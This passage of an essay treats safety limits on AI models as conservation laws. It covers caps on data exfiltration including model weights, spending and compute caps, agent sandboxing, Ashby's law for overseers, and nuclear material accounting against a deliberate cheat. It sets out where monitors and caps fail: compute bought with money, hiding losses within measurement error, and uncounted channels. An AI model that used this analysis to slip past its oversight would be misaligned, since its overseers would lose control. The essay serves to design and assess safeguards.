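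This does not settle the matter, because the derivation also runs the other way, from conservation to symmetry. In *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-Laws?*, Shi (2025) calls it a puzzle that physicists nevertheless use the symmetry to explain the conservation law. In *Explanations by Constraint*, Lange (2023) reports that the philosopher David Albert thinks the actual fundamental laws explain it instead. Lange answers that the symmetry is a law about laws, and would have held even if energy had not been conserved. Albert and Lange disagree about what would have been true under different laws, and the mathematics they share cannot decide that.

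When Lange wrote in 2011, physicists did not know whether conservation of baryon number was a constraint or merely reflected the forces that operate at low energies. Baryon number is, roughly, a count of baryons, the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons. The proton is the lightest baryon, so it cannot decay into lighter particles without changing the count. If the law is a constraint, it explains why protons last. If it merely reflects low-energy forces, it could fail at higher energies, and protons might decay after an extremely long time. Both possibilities are compatible with the countless protons that have not decayed.

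In his 2017 book *Because Without Cause*, Lange leaves it to science to settle questions such as whether conservation of energy is in fact a constraint, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes in its review. He does quote the physicists Richard Feynman and Eugene Wigner describing conservation laws as something like constraints.

### Can anyone tell which it is?

In *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, Holly Andersen (2017) doubts that science can settle whether a single law is a constraint or merely follows from the force laws. She discusses Lange's analogy of two judges who each sentence a drug offender to five years. They may have reached the same figure separately, or a mandatory minimum sentence may have bound them both. Anyone can look up the statute to find out which, but physicists have nothing similar to consult. They can only test whole packages of laws and mathematics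 together, and Andersen thinks the same law can be a constraint in one package and a consequence of the force laws in another. She compares this to a line drawing of a cube that can be seen as coming out of the page or going into it, with nothing in the lines to make either view the right one.

Lange had already rejected a similar view of Peter Kosso's, on which a symmetry's status depends on its connections with the rest of nature. Lange thinks it depends on whether the symmetry would still have held if the interactions had been different. In the interview with Marshall, he argues that finding out what would have happened is not mysterious, because we extrapolate from observations just as we do for distant parts of the universe. This is more convincing for his example, a glass of water at a different temperature, than for a universe with an extra force. Still, physicists have some evidence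 about extra forces, because they discovered the nuclear forces long after they had accepted conservation of energy, and those forces turned out to conserve it too. We would expect this if conservation of energy is a constraint, though it could also be a coincidence.

Juha Saatsi (2018), in *A pluralist account of non-causal explanation in science and mathematics*, makes a different objection, that necessity does not explain much. One of Lange's examples is a mother who cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. Whatever method she tries, she fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Saatsi agrees that this is mathematically necessary, but argues that a person could follow a logical proof that 23 strawberries won't work and still understand the problem poorly. They would understand it better if they knew how the outcome depends on the numbers, for instance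 that 24 strawberries would have been fine.

Saatsi also questions whether some of Lange's constraints are as independent of causes as they seem. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, has at least four positions where it can balance. Lange attributes this to the mathematical shape of the set of all its positions, and says it holds whatever forces are acting. Saatsi replies that the number depends on the forces. If they pulled upwards above the centre and downwards below it, he says, there would be at least eight.

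In *Because Without Cause*, the book Saatsi was reviewing, Lange had already argued against a related account, James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. According to Lauren Ross's *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences*, Lange argued that constraints are fixed and offer no obvious variable to change, so asking what would happen if they were different doesn't help explain anything. Saatsi concedes that nobody knows how many of Lange's cases his own approach can cover. Even if Lange is right about explanation, Saatsi's point is useful to someone who has to rely on a limit, because a proof that the limit holds is more valuable if it also shows which changes would raise it.

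### Constraints that people can move

Banks and computer systems don't get their limits from symmetries of nature, so it matters whether the idea of a constraint works outside fundamental physics. Ross argues that it does, and that some constraints in the life and social sciences are causes of a special kind. A large blood clot that forms in a leg vein can lodge in the lungs but not the liver, because the vein leads to the lungs. She borrows a simpler example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A switch determines whether current flows, but the wiring determines whether the current rings a bell or lights a bulb, no matter how someone flicks the switch.

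For Ross, a causal constraint limits the possible outcomes, lies outside the process it limits, stays relatively fixed, and guides the outcome without triggering it. Such constraints can still vary or be changed. For example, blood vessels differ from person to person and an electrician can move a wire, but nobody can change the conservation of energy.

Lange has since found constraints outside physics, and his best example comes from the history of languages. Sometimes two vowels merge, and words that used to sound different come to sound the same. Linguists hold that a language cannot undo a complete merger on its own. Children learn from the speech around them, which no longer shows which words had which vowel. The limit holds whatever causes the language to change, because the information needed to restore the original vowels is gone.

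Some vowel mergers appear to reverse. Linguists then find either that some speakers had kept the two vowels apart all along, or that people who still distinguished them had moved in from elsewhere. Similarly, when a turbine in a tank seems to beat the Betz limit, engineers look for a store or inflow of energy that they missed. The rule that mergers don't reverse is secure for a community where nobody still distinguishes the vowels and nobody who does moves in. It applies to a real town only as far as the town meets those conditions.

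### A test for safety claims

Lange's test applies to safety claims if we replace kinds of force with kinds of policy. A limit is constraint-like if it follows from the set-up for every policy, and coincidence-like if the safeguard happened to stop each policy anyone tried. We can tell which it is by asking whether the limit would still have held against a policy nobody had thought of.

Two savings accounts hold £20,000 each. The bank has locked one for a year, during which its payment system carries out no withdrawals from it. The other is open, but a clerk reads every withdrawal request and refuses any that looks fraudulent. Over the year, thieves send the same forty requests to both accounts, and the owners send none. The clerk spots clumsy signatures on some requests and wrong dates of birth on others, and refuses one because the owner had mentioned being abroad. At the end of the year,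 each account has had forty attempts and forty refusals, and has lost no money.

Now suppose a forty-first thief had come with a perfect signature and all the right personal details. The thief would have got nothing from the locked account, because the payment system doesn't use signatures or personal details. That one fact explains all forty earlier refusals and covers the new thief too. The clerk might have noticed something odd, or might have paid, because the clerk caught each kind of fraud for a separate reason, and none of those reasons need apply to the next kind. The clerk's success is good evidence of skill against thieves like those forty, but no number of refusals could guarantee that the clerk would stop every thief.

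Either kind of safeguard can be a person or a machine. A clerk who obeys orders to refuse every request is as good as a lock. Software that has learned to recognise past frauds is in the same position as the watchful clerk, even if it is much quicker.

A constraint-like limit can cap a possible loss without eliminating it. If the payment system released at most £200 a day and the owner checked the account every 30 days, a thief could take no more than £6,000 between checks, however good the forgery. Halving the daily cap, or checking twice as often, would halve the possible loss, which is the kind of information Saatsi asks for. A clerk working alongside the cap would probably keep actual losses far lower, but the £6,000 limit would not depend on the clerk.

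Andersen's objection is much weaker here than in physics, because a bank's payment software contains written rules. Engineers can read them and find out whether any of them releases money from a locked account. But the lock doesn't stop an employee who can change the release date, or a thief who persuades the owner to hand over other money. "Every policy" therefore means every policy that has to work through the payment system and cannot alter it. Someone has to check separately that the thieves are limited to such policies.

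Many safety claims combine both kinds of limit, including the earlier claim about AI outputs picked at random for human review. The limit on the chance that an output escapes review is constraint-like, because if the model cannot predict or influence the draw, no policy can raise that chance. The limit on harm also depends on reviewers recognising every harmful output they see. If the only evidence for this assumption is that they recognised every example they were shown, the assumption is coincidence-like, and so is the limit on harm.

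This matters more for AI models than for turbines. Physicists have a short, well-tested list of forces, so an engineer can rely on conservation of energy without knowing whether it is a constraint. Nobody has a comparable list of the policies that training could produce. A safety argument that checks known strategies one at a time can therefore fail if its list is incomplete, but a limit that follows from the set-up doesn't depend on such a list.

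## Which quantities can be limited at the boundary whatever the model wants?

No thief could take more than £6,000 from the savings account, because the payment system counted pounds and stopped paying at a fixed amount. To set a similar limit for an AI model, people have to choose something to count. They could count data, money, computing time or actions, but they mostly want to limit these in order to limit harm.

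We can draw a control volume around the model, its files and the computers it runs on, and write a balance equation for each quantity. Suppose that a company gives a purchasing agent a prepaid card with £500 on it and no overdraft. The agent can't create pounds, so its spending for the month is at most

£500 + any money that comes in.

If the agent sells old office chairs for £300 and the money goes onto the card, the limit rises to £800. The company can rely on this limit only if it knows about every inflow.

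The company could instead have the card issuer refuse any payment that would take the month's total above £500. The chairs then make no difference. In the same way, a turnstile that locks after 500 people have gone through lets out at most 500, however many are in the building. A cap at the exit can do the job that a conservation law does for an engineer, but unlike a conservation law, it works only if somebody builds and maintains it.

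For each quantity, we need to know whether we can count it as it crosses the boundary, whether something outside the model can enforce a limit on that count, and whether the model can create more of it. Whether the model can create more matters even if we cap how much crosses, because some things multiply afterward.

| Quantity | Can we count it at the boundary? | Can something outside the model enforce a cap? | Can the model create more? |
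|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent out | Yes | Yes, network equipment | Yes, but not information about a secret it has no clue to |
| Money paid out | Yes | Yes, a bank | No, but it may be able to earn some |
| Computing time | Yes | Yes, an operating system | No, but it may use the time more efficiently or rent more |
| Permitted actions | Yes, once someone defines an action | Yes, an operating system | Not if it cannot change its own permissions |
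| Harm | Mostly not until afterwards | Only indirectly | Yes |

### How fast data can leave

Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured information by the number of messages that a sender could have chosen. Choosing one of N equally likely messages produces log₂ N bits, so choosing one of the 32 symbols on a teletype machine produces 5 bits. If some messages are likelier than others, the average is the entropy,

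H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each message. This entropy measures uncertainty about a message, and is a different quantity from the entropy in an engineer's energy calculations.

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry bits. For a channel without noise, Shannon defined it as

C = lim log₂ N(T) / T as T grows,

where N(T) is the number of different signals that the channel allows in a time T. A teletype that sends ten symbols a second, in any order, has a capacity of 50 bits per second. Noise can only reduce the rate. One of Shannon's examples is a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It delivers only 919 bits of information per second, because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong.

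Now suppose that a company wants to protect one terabyte of data. It could be a customer database or the model's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network device outside the model limits all outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, so if the data is incompressible, sending it takes at least

1,000 / 10 = 100 days.

No encoding can get a 1-terabyte file through a link limited to 10 gigabytes a day in under 100 days. After 99 days, the link has carried at most 990 gigabytes, or 7.92 trillion bits, while the file contains 8 trillion. The file could be any of 2 to the power of 8 trillion possibilities, but the recipient can have received only 2 to the power of 7.92 trillion different messages, so the chance of reconstructing the right file is at most one in 2 to the power of 80 billion. The limit therefore acts as a constraint however the model behaves.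 A security team that inspected the traffic every 30 days would have three chances to notice the transfer before it could finish.

The word "incompressible" matters because the minimum time depends on the entropy of the data rather than the size of the file. Shannon considers a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 7/4 bits per letter, so storing each letter in two bits wastes space. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses 7/4 bits per letter on average, and Shannon proved that no code can do better. A terabyte of these letters, stored at two bits each, would shrink to 875 gigabytes, and the minimum time would fall to 87.5 days.

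How much data must be sent also depends on what the recipient already knows. Shannon points out that nobody needs a channel to send the digits of π, because a second machine can calculate them at the other end. Similarly, a recipient who already had nine tenths of the company's terabyte would need only ten days to get the rest. If data can also leave through a channel that nobody has counted, the whole calculation is invalid.

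A model's contact with the world is usually a long exchange in which each side reacts to the other. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) extends the counting to this case. Suppose a deterministic gateway stands between the model and an outside observer. Whatever strategy the model uses, the most that can leak is the logarithm of the number of different outputs the observer could see when using the most revealing strategy.

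Mestel also proves that the leak from a gateway with a finite number of internal states grows in proportion to either time or the logarithm of time. A gateway that passes on one yes or no every second can leak a million bits in a million seconds. One that passes on a single alarm and then goes silent can leak only about 20 bits in that time, because the observer learns only whether and when the alarm came. Mestel gives an efficient procedure for determining which growth rate a design has, so an engineer can check the gateway without studying the model.

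### Secrets the model has never received

The limits so far depend on a device at the exit. Information theory also has a result that works more like a conservation law, the data-processing inequality. Let X be a secret, Y everything the model has received, including its training data, and Z anything the model produces. If the model's only connection with the secret is through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

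where I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits that Y reveals about X on average. The model's output can't reveal more about the secret than its inputs did.

For example, suppose a company picks a six-digit safe code at random and keeps it out of everything the model sees. The model's chance of guessing the code on its first try is one in a million, however intelligent it is. If someone tells the model that the last digit is even, the chance rises to one in 500,000, and thinking about the hint for a year won't raise it further. In the balance equation, the creation term for information about the secret is zero or negative, as it was for burger patties in a restaurant that cannot make its own.

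Processing can create other kinds of information. A program that tosses a coin produces a new bit each time. But *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that information created during processing is irrelevant to anything that came earlier, so coin tosses won't help anyone open the safe.

Leaving all the dangerous documents out of a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't learn anything dangerous. Shannon's theory doesn't count what a model works out from its data as new information, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows everything the data implies. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of its games without any human data. The rules and the learning procedure are both simple to describe, so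 by Shannon's measure AlphaZero learned next to nothing, yet it became better than any human player. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike Shannon's measure, epiplexity can increase through computation alone. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the same distinction to physics, where processing data can make hidden structure usable without adding any entropy.

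Withholding information therefore works for randomly chosen facts, such as passwords and keys, but much less well for facts a capable model could derive, such as the strategy of a game or a chemistry result that follows from known ones.

### Money, computing time and permitted actions

A card issuer can hold a company's purchasing agent to a £500 limit by refusing any payment that would exceed it, as long as the agent can't change the issuer's software. Like the lock on the savings account, this works even if the agent ignores its instructions. If the company only told the agent to spend no more than £500, the limit would depend on the agent's obedience, which we can't assume in a black-box argument.

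The cap covers only direct spending. An agent that can sign contracts or order goods on credit can commit the company to far more than £500 without paying anything. To limit those commitments, the company has to count them separately or withhold the authority to make them.

Operating systems have long capped computing time by counting the processor time a program uses and stopping the program when it reaches its quota. A model under such a cap can't get more time, but the cap doesn't limit what it can achieve in that time, because it may find a more efficient method. For example, finding a name in a list of a million can take a million comparisons if the list is unsorted, but only about 20 if it is sorted.

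A model may also be able to exchange one quantity for another. Suppose the operating system limits the purchasing agent to 100 processor hours, and a cloud company rents out the same kind of processor for £2 an hour. If the agent is allowed to spend its £500 on renting processors, it can get another 250 hours, so the real limit is 350 hours.

Without the issuer's cap on payments, the limit would also depend on what the agent could earn. If each rented hour earned £1, the first 250 hours would pay for another 125, those would pay for another 62.5, and so on, up to a total of 500 hours. If each hour earned £3, every round of rentals would be larger than the last, and the total would have no limit. The cap on payments holds the agent to 250 hours in either case, which is a good reason to cap outgoing payments rather than the starting balance.

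Permissions limit which actions a model can take. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends least privilege, under which an agent has only the abilities its current task requires and needs explicit authorisation for more. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for instance, works in an isolated environment with no network access by default and can edit only the files in its current workspace. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces these limits. The companion report also cites Anthropic's view that isolation has to cover both files and the network, because a compromised agent could use either to escape the restrictions on the other.

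These limits are only as good as the settings people choose. Developers can build in restrictions, but the organisation that deploys an agent often decides what it is allowed to access. The companion report cites a warning from Huawei Cloud about running the open-source agent OpenClaw directly on a computer with the user's own permissions, because an attacker who takes over the agent then controls the whole machine. Huawei Cloud advises customers not to save time by granting permissions with a single click.

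Counting actions also requires a sensible unit. A limit of 20 emails a day doesn't restrict how many people receive each one, and a single database command can read one record or delete all of them. Even if the operating system enforces a limit exactly, that limit may barely restrict what the model can do.

### Why harm is different

Even an exact cap on information can allow very different amounts of harm. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses the Miracle Theorem. If a channel's capacity is k bits, measured by how much it can improve an observer's chance of guessing a secret, then seeing its output multiplies the observer's expected gain by at most 2ᵏ. This worst-case bound holds whatever the observer knew beforehand and whatever they are trying to achieve, as long as their gains are never negative,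 but it limits the ratio of the gains, not their absolute size.

Alvim and colleagues show the weakness with a system that has 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program reveals the password of one user, picked at random, which leaks 10 bits. If an attacker needs all 1,000 passwords, the leak raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. If the attacker needs only one account, no matter whose, the leak raises it from one in 1,024 to certainty. The same 10 bits multiply the chance by 1,024 in both cases. A cap on bits therefore protects well when the attacker starts with almost no chance, as with a long random key, and poorly when the attacker needs only a few bits.

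A very short message can do damage. If a nurse asks a model for a dose and it answers "100 mg" when the right answer is "10 mg", the harm comes from one extra character. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day slows the theft of a terabyte, but it still allows ten billion characters a day, so it would not prevent this mistake or a deliberate lie of the same length.

Harm can also grow after it crosses the boundary. A burning match releases about a kilojoule of energy, and a kilogram of dry wood releases roughly 16,000 times as much. When a match starts a forest fire, energy is conserved because the wood already contained the energy that the fire releases. But damage isn't conserved, so limiting the match's energy doesn't limit the damage from the fire.

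A false rumour can spread in a similar way. If a model tells one person and the number of believers doubles every day, 1,024 people believe it after ten days and more than a million after twenty, although the model sent only one message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* raises a related concern that failures in groups of AI agents can cascade and compound through shared components and feedback loops. A balance equation for harm in the world has to include both the flow from the model and growth outside it, and a cap at the model's boundary controls only the flow.

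People can make the growth term negative by correcting the rumour or restoring deleted files from a backup. If they stopped the rumour after five days, it would have reached 32 people rather than a million. So the speed of the response may matter more than the size of the original flow, and no device at the model's boundary determines that speed.

A cap on flow can limit harm if we also know the most harm that each unit can do. Suppose that a model may take at most n actions, that no action can cause more than L of harm, and that taking actions together does not make them worse. Then

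harm ≤ n × L.

If a payment system limits a customer-service model to 20 refunds a day of at most £50 each, the model can lose the company at most £1,000 a day in refunds. For a model that writes software for a power station, a developer can still limit the number of actions, n, but the largest loss from each action, L, depends on the power station and on everyone who relies on it. Someone has to estimate L using, for example, engineering or medical knowledge, and the estimate can be wrong even if the count at the boundary is perfect.

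### Ashby's law and the simple overseer

If caps on flow are not enough, somebody has to watch what the model does and respond to it. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a law about how much a regulator of this kind can achieve. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The law of requisite variety concerns disturbances D, a regulator's responses R and the resulting outcomes E. In its simplest form it is

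H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R),

where H is Shannon's entropy. To make the outcomes more predictable than the disturbances, the regulator has to vary its responses.

The law assumes that if the regulator always gave the same response, the outcomes would be at least as uncertain as the disturbances. This is true, for example, when different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response.

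A dial has 1,024 positions in a circle, numbered from 0 to 1,023. A disturbance moves it to a random position, and an overseer who can see the dial may turn it back by one of 16 fixed amounts. The disturbance has an entropy of 10 bits and the response has at most 4, so the outcome must have at least 6, which means at least 64 possible outcomes. The overseer can achieve this minimum with the amounts 0, 64, 128 and so on up to 960, because one of them always brings the dial back to a position from 0 to 63.

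No overseer with the same 16 amounts can do better, however fast or intelligent, because each amount brings only one starting position to any given final position. At most 16 starting positions can therefore end up in the same place, so the 1,024 starting positions must lead to at least 64 different final positions. If only one final position is acceptable, the overseer fails from at least 1,008 starting positions.

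Shannon had proved a closely related theorem about noise. The line that gets one digit in a hundred wrong loses 81 bits of information per second. An observer who sees both ends can send corrections over a separate line, but the second line must carry at least 81 bits per second to remove all but a tiny fraction of the errors.

Does it follow that a simple overseer can't keep a complex model safe? It does not, because many overseers can block an action, and blocking breaks the law's condition. Suppose that a model may make any of 1,024 proposals, all equally likely, and that the overseer can only approve or block. If the overseer blocks, all 1,024 proposals lead to the same outcome, which is that nothing happens. Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If as many as k disturbances can lead to the same outcome under one response, then

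H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − log₂ k.

Here the right-hand side is at most 10 − 0 − 10 = 0, even for an overseer who always blocks. Entropy can't be negative anyway, so the law no longer rules anything out. The locked savings account also had only one response, and it was safe from every thief.

An overseer who blocks everything also loses all the useful work. If 1,000 of the proposals are useful and 24 are harmful, the overseer still needs only two responses, but must know which proposals are harmful to get every decision right. Having enough responses is necessary under Ashby's law, but it doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to use them.

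The data-processing inequality applies to the overseer as well as to the model. Suppose the overseer sees only a label that puts each proposal in one of eight categories. If a harmful proposal and a useful one have the same label, the overseer has no basis for treating them differently, however carefully they study the label. The overseer could read the full proposals instead, but would then have to understand them.

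Ashby's law limits the overseer most when doing nothing is also dangerous. If a model is balancing the supply and demand of a power grid, blocking all its commands could cause a blackout. The overseer has to replace a bad command with a good one, and the right replacement depends on the state of the grid. An overseer with only 16 standard replacements is in the same position as the person turning the dial. They can handle more situations only if they have more replacements or if the grid can tolerate a wider range of outcomes.

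## How well does a conservation law work against a deliberate cheat?

Nuclear inspectors have to allow for falsified readings, which an engineer testing a wind turbine can usually ignore. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. That plutonium could also go into a bomb, and a government or an employee might secretly remove some. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for such losses with a system of checks called safeguards, which is based on a balance equation. Plutonium doesn't vanish, so if a plant holds less than it should, the rest must be somewhere else.

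The agency's rules, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, set the goal of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material away from peaceful use, and a significant quantity is roughly the amount somebody might be able to make a bomb from. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives this amount as 8 kg for plutonium, and the time limit for "timely" detection as a month after a sudden diversion.

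### The material balance

Nuclear accountants call their control volume a material balance area. As the IAEA (2022) defines it in its safeguards glossary, this is an area where people can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and can also determine the whole stock when necessary. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator measures everything on hand. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is

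MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

The terms are:

- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period.
- X is the sum of all increases, such as deliveries.
- Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments and measured waste.
- PE is the physical inventory at the end.

Suppose a small plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, and sends out 985 kg as product and waste. According to its books, it should have 55 kg left. If the staff measure only 52 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

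Plutonium is not strictly conserved, because reactors create it and plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium. Accountants calculate these amounts and enter them under X and Y. The balance works even when the creation term isn't zero, because they know its value.

At a plant that handles only sealed, countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the MUF should be exactly zero, and any other result means something is wrong. A bank's count of pounds or a network device's count of bytes is similar. But a reprocessing plant dissolves fuel and pumps the liquid through tanks and pipes, and staff must estimate its plutonium content from volumes and samples. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. The IAEA therefore expects a nonzero MUF at such plants even when everyone is honest. The MUF can be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

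### The detection threshold

Let L be the amount that has really gone missing and e the combined error of all the measurements. Then

MUF = L + e.

Inspectors can calculate the sum, but not L and e separately. A MUF of 3 kg could mean that somebody took 3 kg and the measurements were perfect, or nobody took anything and the measurements were off by 3 kg.

Inspectors can still estimate how large the error is likely to be. If the relative error is δ and the plant processes an amount A between inventories, the error's standard deviation (its typical size) is σ = δA. With a relative error of 1%, σ is 10 kg for the small plant.

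Suppose that the errors follow the usual bell curve around zero. An honest plant's MUF will then exceed 1.645σ in 5% of periods, so an alarm set at that level has a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the small plant, the alarm goes off above 16.45 kg. If exactly 16.45 kg is missing, the alarm has only a 50% chance of going off, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To give a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645σ larger. This gives the formula for the detection threshold E:

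E = 2 × 1.645σ = 3.29δA.

For the small plant, E is 32.9 kg, or about four significant quantities.

The 95% is the chance of an alarm if an amount E is missing. The chance that material is missing if there is an alarm also depends on how common diversion is. Suppose somebody takes an amount E in ten of 1,000 yearly balances and nobody takes anything in the other 990. The inspectors should expect 9.5 genuine alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is genuine.

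### The estimate for Rokkasho

In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied this formula to a large reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho, designed to take 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. With a 1% error and one inventory a year, the threshold was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of reprocessing, revisited the estimate in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

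Working backwards, 246 kg implies that the plant would process about 7,480 kg of plutonium a year, with a σ of about 75 kg. The formula for the bell curve then gives the chance of an alarm for any loss:

| Plutonium missing after a year | Chance of an alarm, small plant | Chance of an alarm, Rokkasho |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 8 kg | 20% | 6% |
| 33 kg | 95% | 11% |
| 123 kg | Over 99% | 50% |
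| 246 kg | Over 99% | 95% |

At Rokkasho, a loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) would barely change the chance of an alarm. Making the alarm sensitive enough to catch that loss 95% of the time would cause a false alarm in 94% of years when nothing was taken. Kuperman and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Lyman thinks people should tolerate more false alarms, as they do at airport security, but a 94% rate would be unworkable there too.

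The basic figures have changed little since then. The IAEA still gives 1% as the expected error for closing a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant, a value it set in the 1970s. Plants should be able to meet this general standard in normal operation, so a new plant with excellent instruments might do better. But Rokkasho would need an error of about 0.03% to bring the yearly threshold down to 8 kg.

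The agency once used E to set a relaxed goal that plants could meet, but according to Lyman, the criteria it revised in 1991 left that goal out. He suspects that dropping it also hid an embarrassing weakness.

The plant has been under construction since 1993, and Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counts 27 postponements. The local governor expects the company to miss the current deadline, the end of March 2027. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the company plans to extract 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by the 2030 financial year. At that rate, with a 1% error and yearly balances, the threshold would be 105 kg, or about 13 significant quantities.

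### Missing plutonium at Tokai and Thorp

Older plants have had discrepancies on this scale. A plant at Tokai in Japan that made fuel containing plutonium opened in 1988. Plutonium powder stuck to its equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Lyman reports that the instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an error of about 15%, which on 69 kg is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that somebody had taken enough for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the powder directly, but the operator refused.

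A campaign group in Washington made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant down, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Resolving the discrepancy took more than two years after it became public, against a goal of one month. That figure alone does not rule out a loss of 8 kg, since the announcement said only that the MUF was below 10 kg.

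A reprocessing plant on the same site had been running since 1977. In January 2003, Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained, adding up all the years. This was almost 3% of everything the plant had processed. A few months later, officials explained most of the difference:

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Thrown away with liquid waste | 106 |
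| Decayed into americium | 29 |
| Stuck in the metal casings of the fuel | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |

Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since the plutonium in casings and liquid waste is especially hard to measure. Even if the explanation is right, the remainder is more than seven significant quantities.

At Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, a pipe broke beside one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming material, and 83 cubic metres of liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked out. The loss grew for about eight months before anyone noticed. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department found that its figures didn't match, and staff took another month to confirm the leak.

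The first warning came from the accounts, because several of the plant's safety indicators were malfunctioning, but by then nearly 24 significant quantities were missing. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had described the plant's system for frequent balances as fully operational. After the leak, the operator said its accounting system was not meant to track material that closely.

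### What a cheat gains from measurement error

None of these cases is evidence against the conservation law, and nobody has shown that anyone stole plutonium in any of them. Every gram had either decayed or was in the equipment, the waste, a pool of leaked liquid or somebody's possession, but the accounts could not show how much was in each place.

Conservation of matter constrains the operator as much as it constrains a wind turbine. Whatever the operator does, the loss equals the material unaccounted for (MUF) minus the measurement error. If the error cannot exceed some amount, the loss cannot exceed the MUF plus that amount. This limit holds in the worst case, but it can be very loose. If Rokkasho were running at full capacity with a MUF of zero, inspectors could say with 95% confidence only that less than 123 kg was missing.

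Measurement error matters less to an engineer who is only checking for mistakes. The 100-metre wind turbine was advertised at 3.5 megawatts, 23% above the limit of 2.85, so an instrument accurate to 1% would have shown that the claim was false. A dishonest manufacturer who knew about the 1% could have advertised 2.87 megawatts, and the same instrument could not have disproved it. In the same way, an honest process leaves some measurement error, and a cheat can keep a loss small enough to look like part of it.

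The error also has to be outside the cheat's control. Most of the figures in a material balance come from the operator. The IAEA makes its own measurements to verify them, but at Rokkasho it shares an on-site laboratory with the operator to save money. The people who designed the safeguards there credited the safeguards' success mainly to "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the government and the operator. Lyman objects that safeguards are meant for operators who don't cooperate.

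### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

Seals and cameras give inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on weighing plutonium. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors can count it as one item instead of measuring its contents again, which avoids much of the measurement error. Kuperman and colleagues mention seals on tanks of dissolved plutonium and cameras over the pools that hold used fuel. They also warn that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, pumps and valves for seals and cameras to replace good accounting.

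Two imperfect checks can be better than one. If accounting would reveal a certain loss 20% of the time and cameras would reveal it 80% of the time, both would miss it only 16% of the time, provided they fail independently. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing*, wrote a general formula of this kind for two American national laboratories. They could use it only as a rough guide, because they knew of no method for measuring how much the checks depend on each other. The 16% figure would no longer apply if a cheat could interfere with both checks.

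Inspectors can sometimes take a measurement without going inside. Navies are unwilling to let foreign inspectors aboard nuclear submarines, but a reactor, even after it shuts down, gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. Cogswell and Huber (2021), in *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, calculate that a 100 kg detector beneath the berth could check whether the reactor is still on board. It would detect a missing reactor 90% of the time, with 5% false alarms. If another submarine lies alongside, its antineutrinos also reach the detector, and each vessel may need a detector of one or two tonnes.

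More frequent balances reduce the error because less material passes through between inventories. In one week, Rokkasho at full capacity would process about 144 kg of plutonium, and with a 1% error the threshold would be only 4.7 kg. But a full inventory takes about a week, including stopping the plant and cleaning it out, so a plant that took one every week would never run. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which the staff measure or estimate the material in each piece of equipment while the plant runs.

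Hakkila and colleagues calculated how much this could help in the chemical separation area of a plant in South Carolina. They assumed that inspectors could measure as accurately as the operator, and set the false-alarm rate at 5% for each balance. The figures are for a loss of 8 kg within one balance period:

| Time between balances | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% |
| 30 days | 82% |
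| 180 days | 25% |
| 360 days | 20% |

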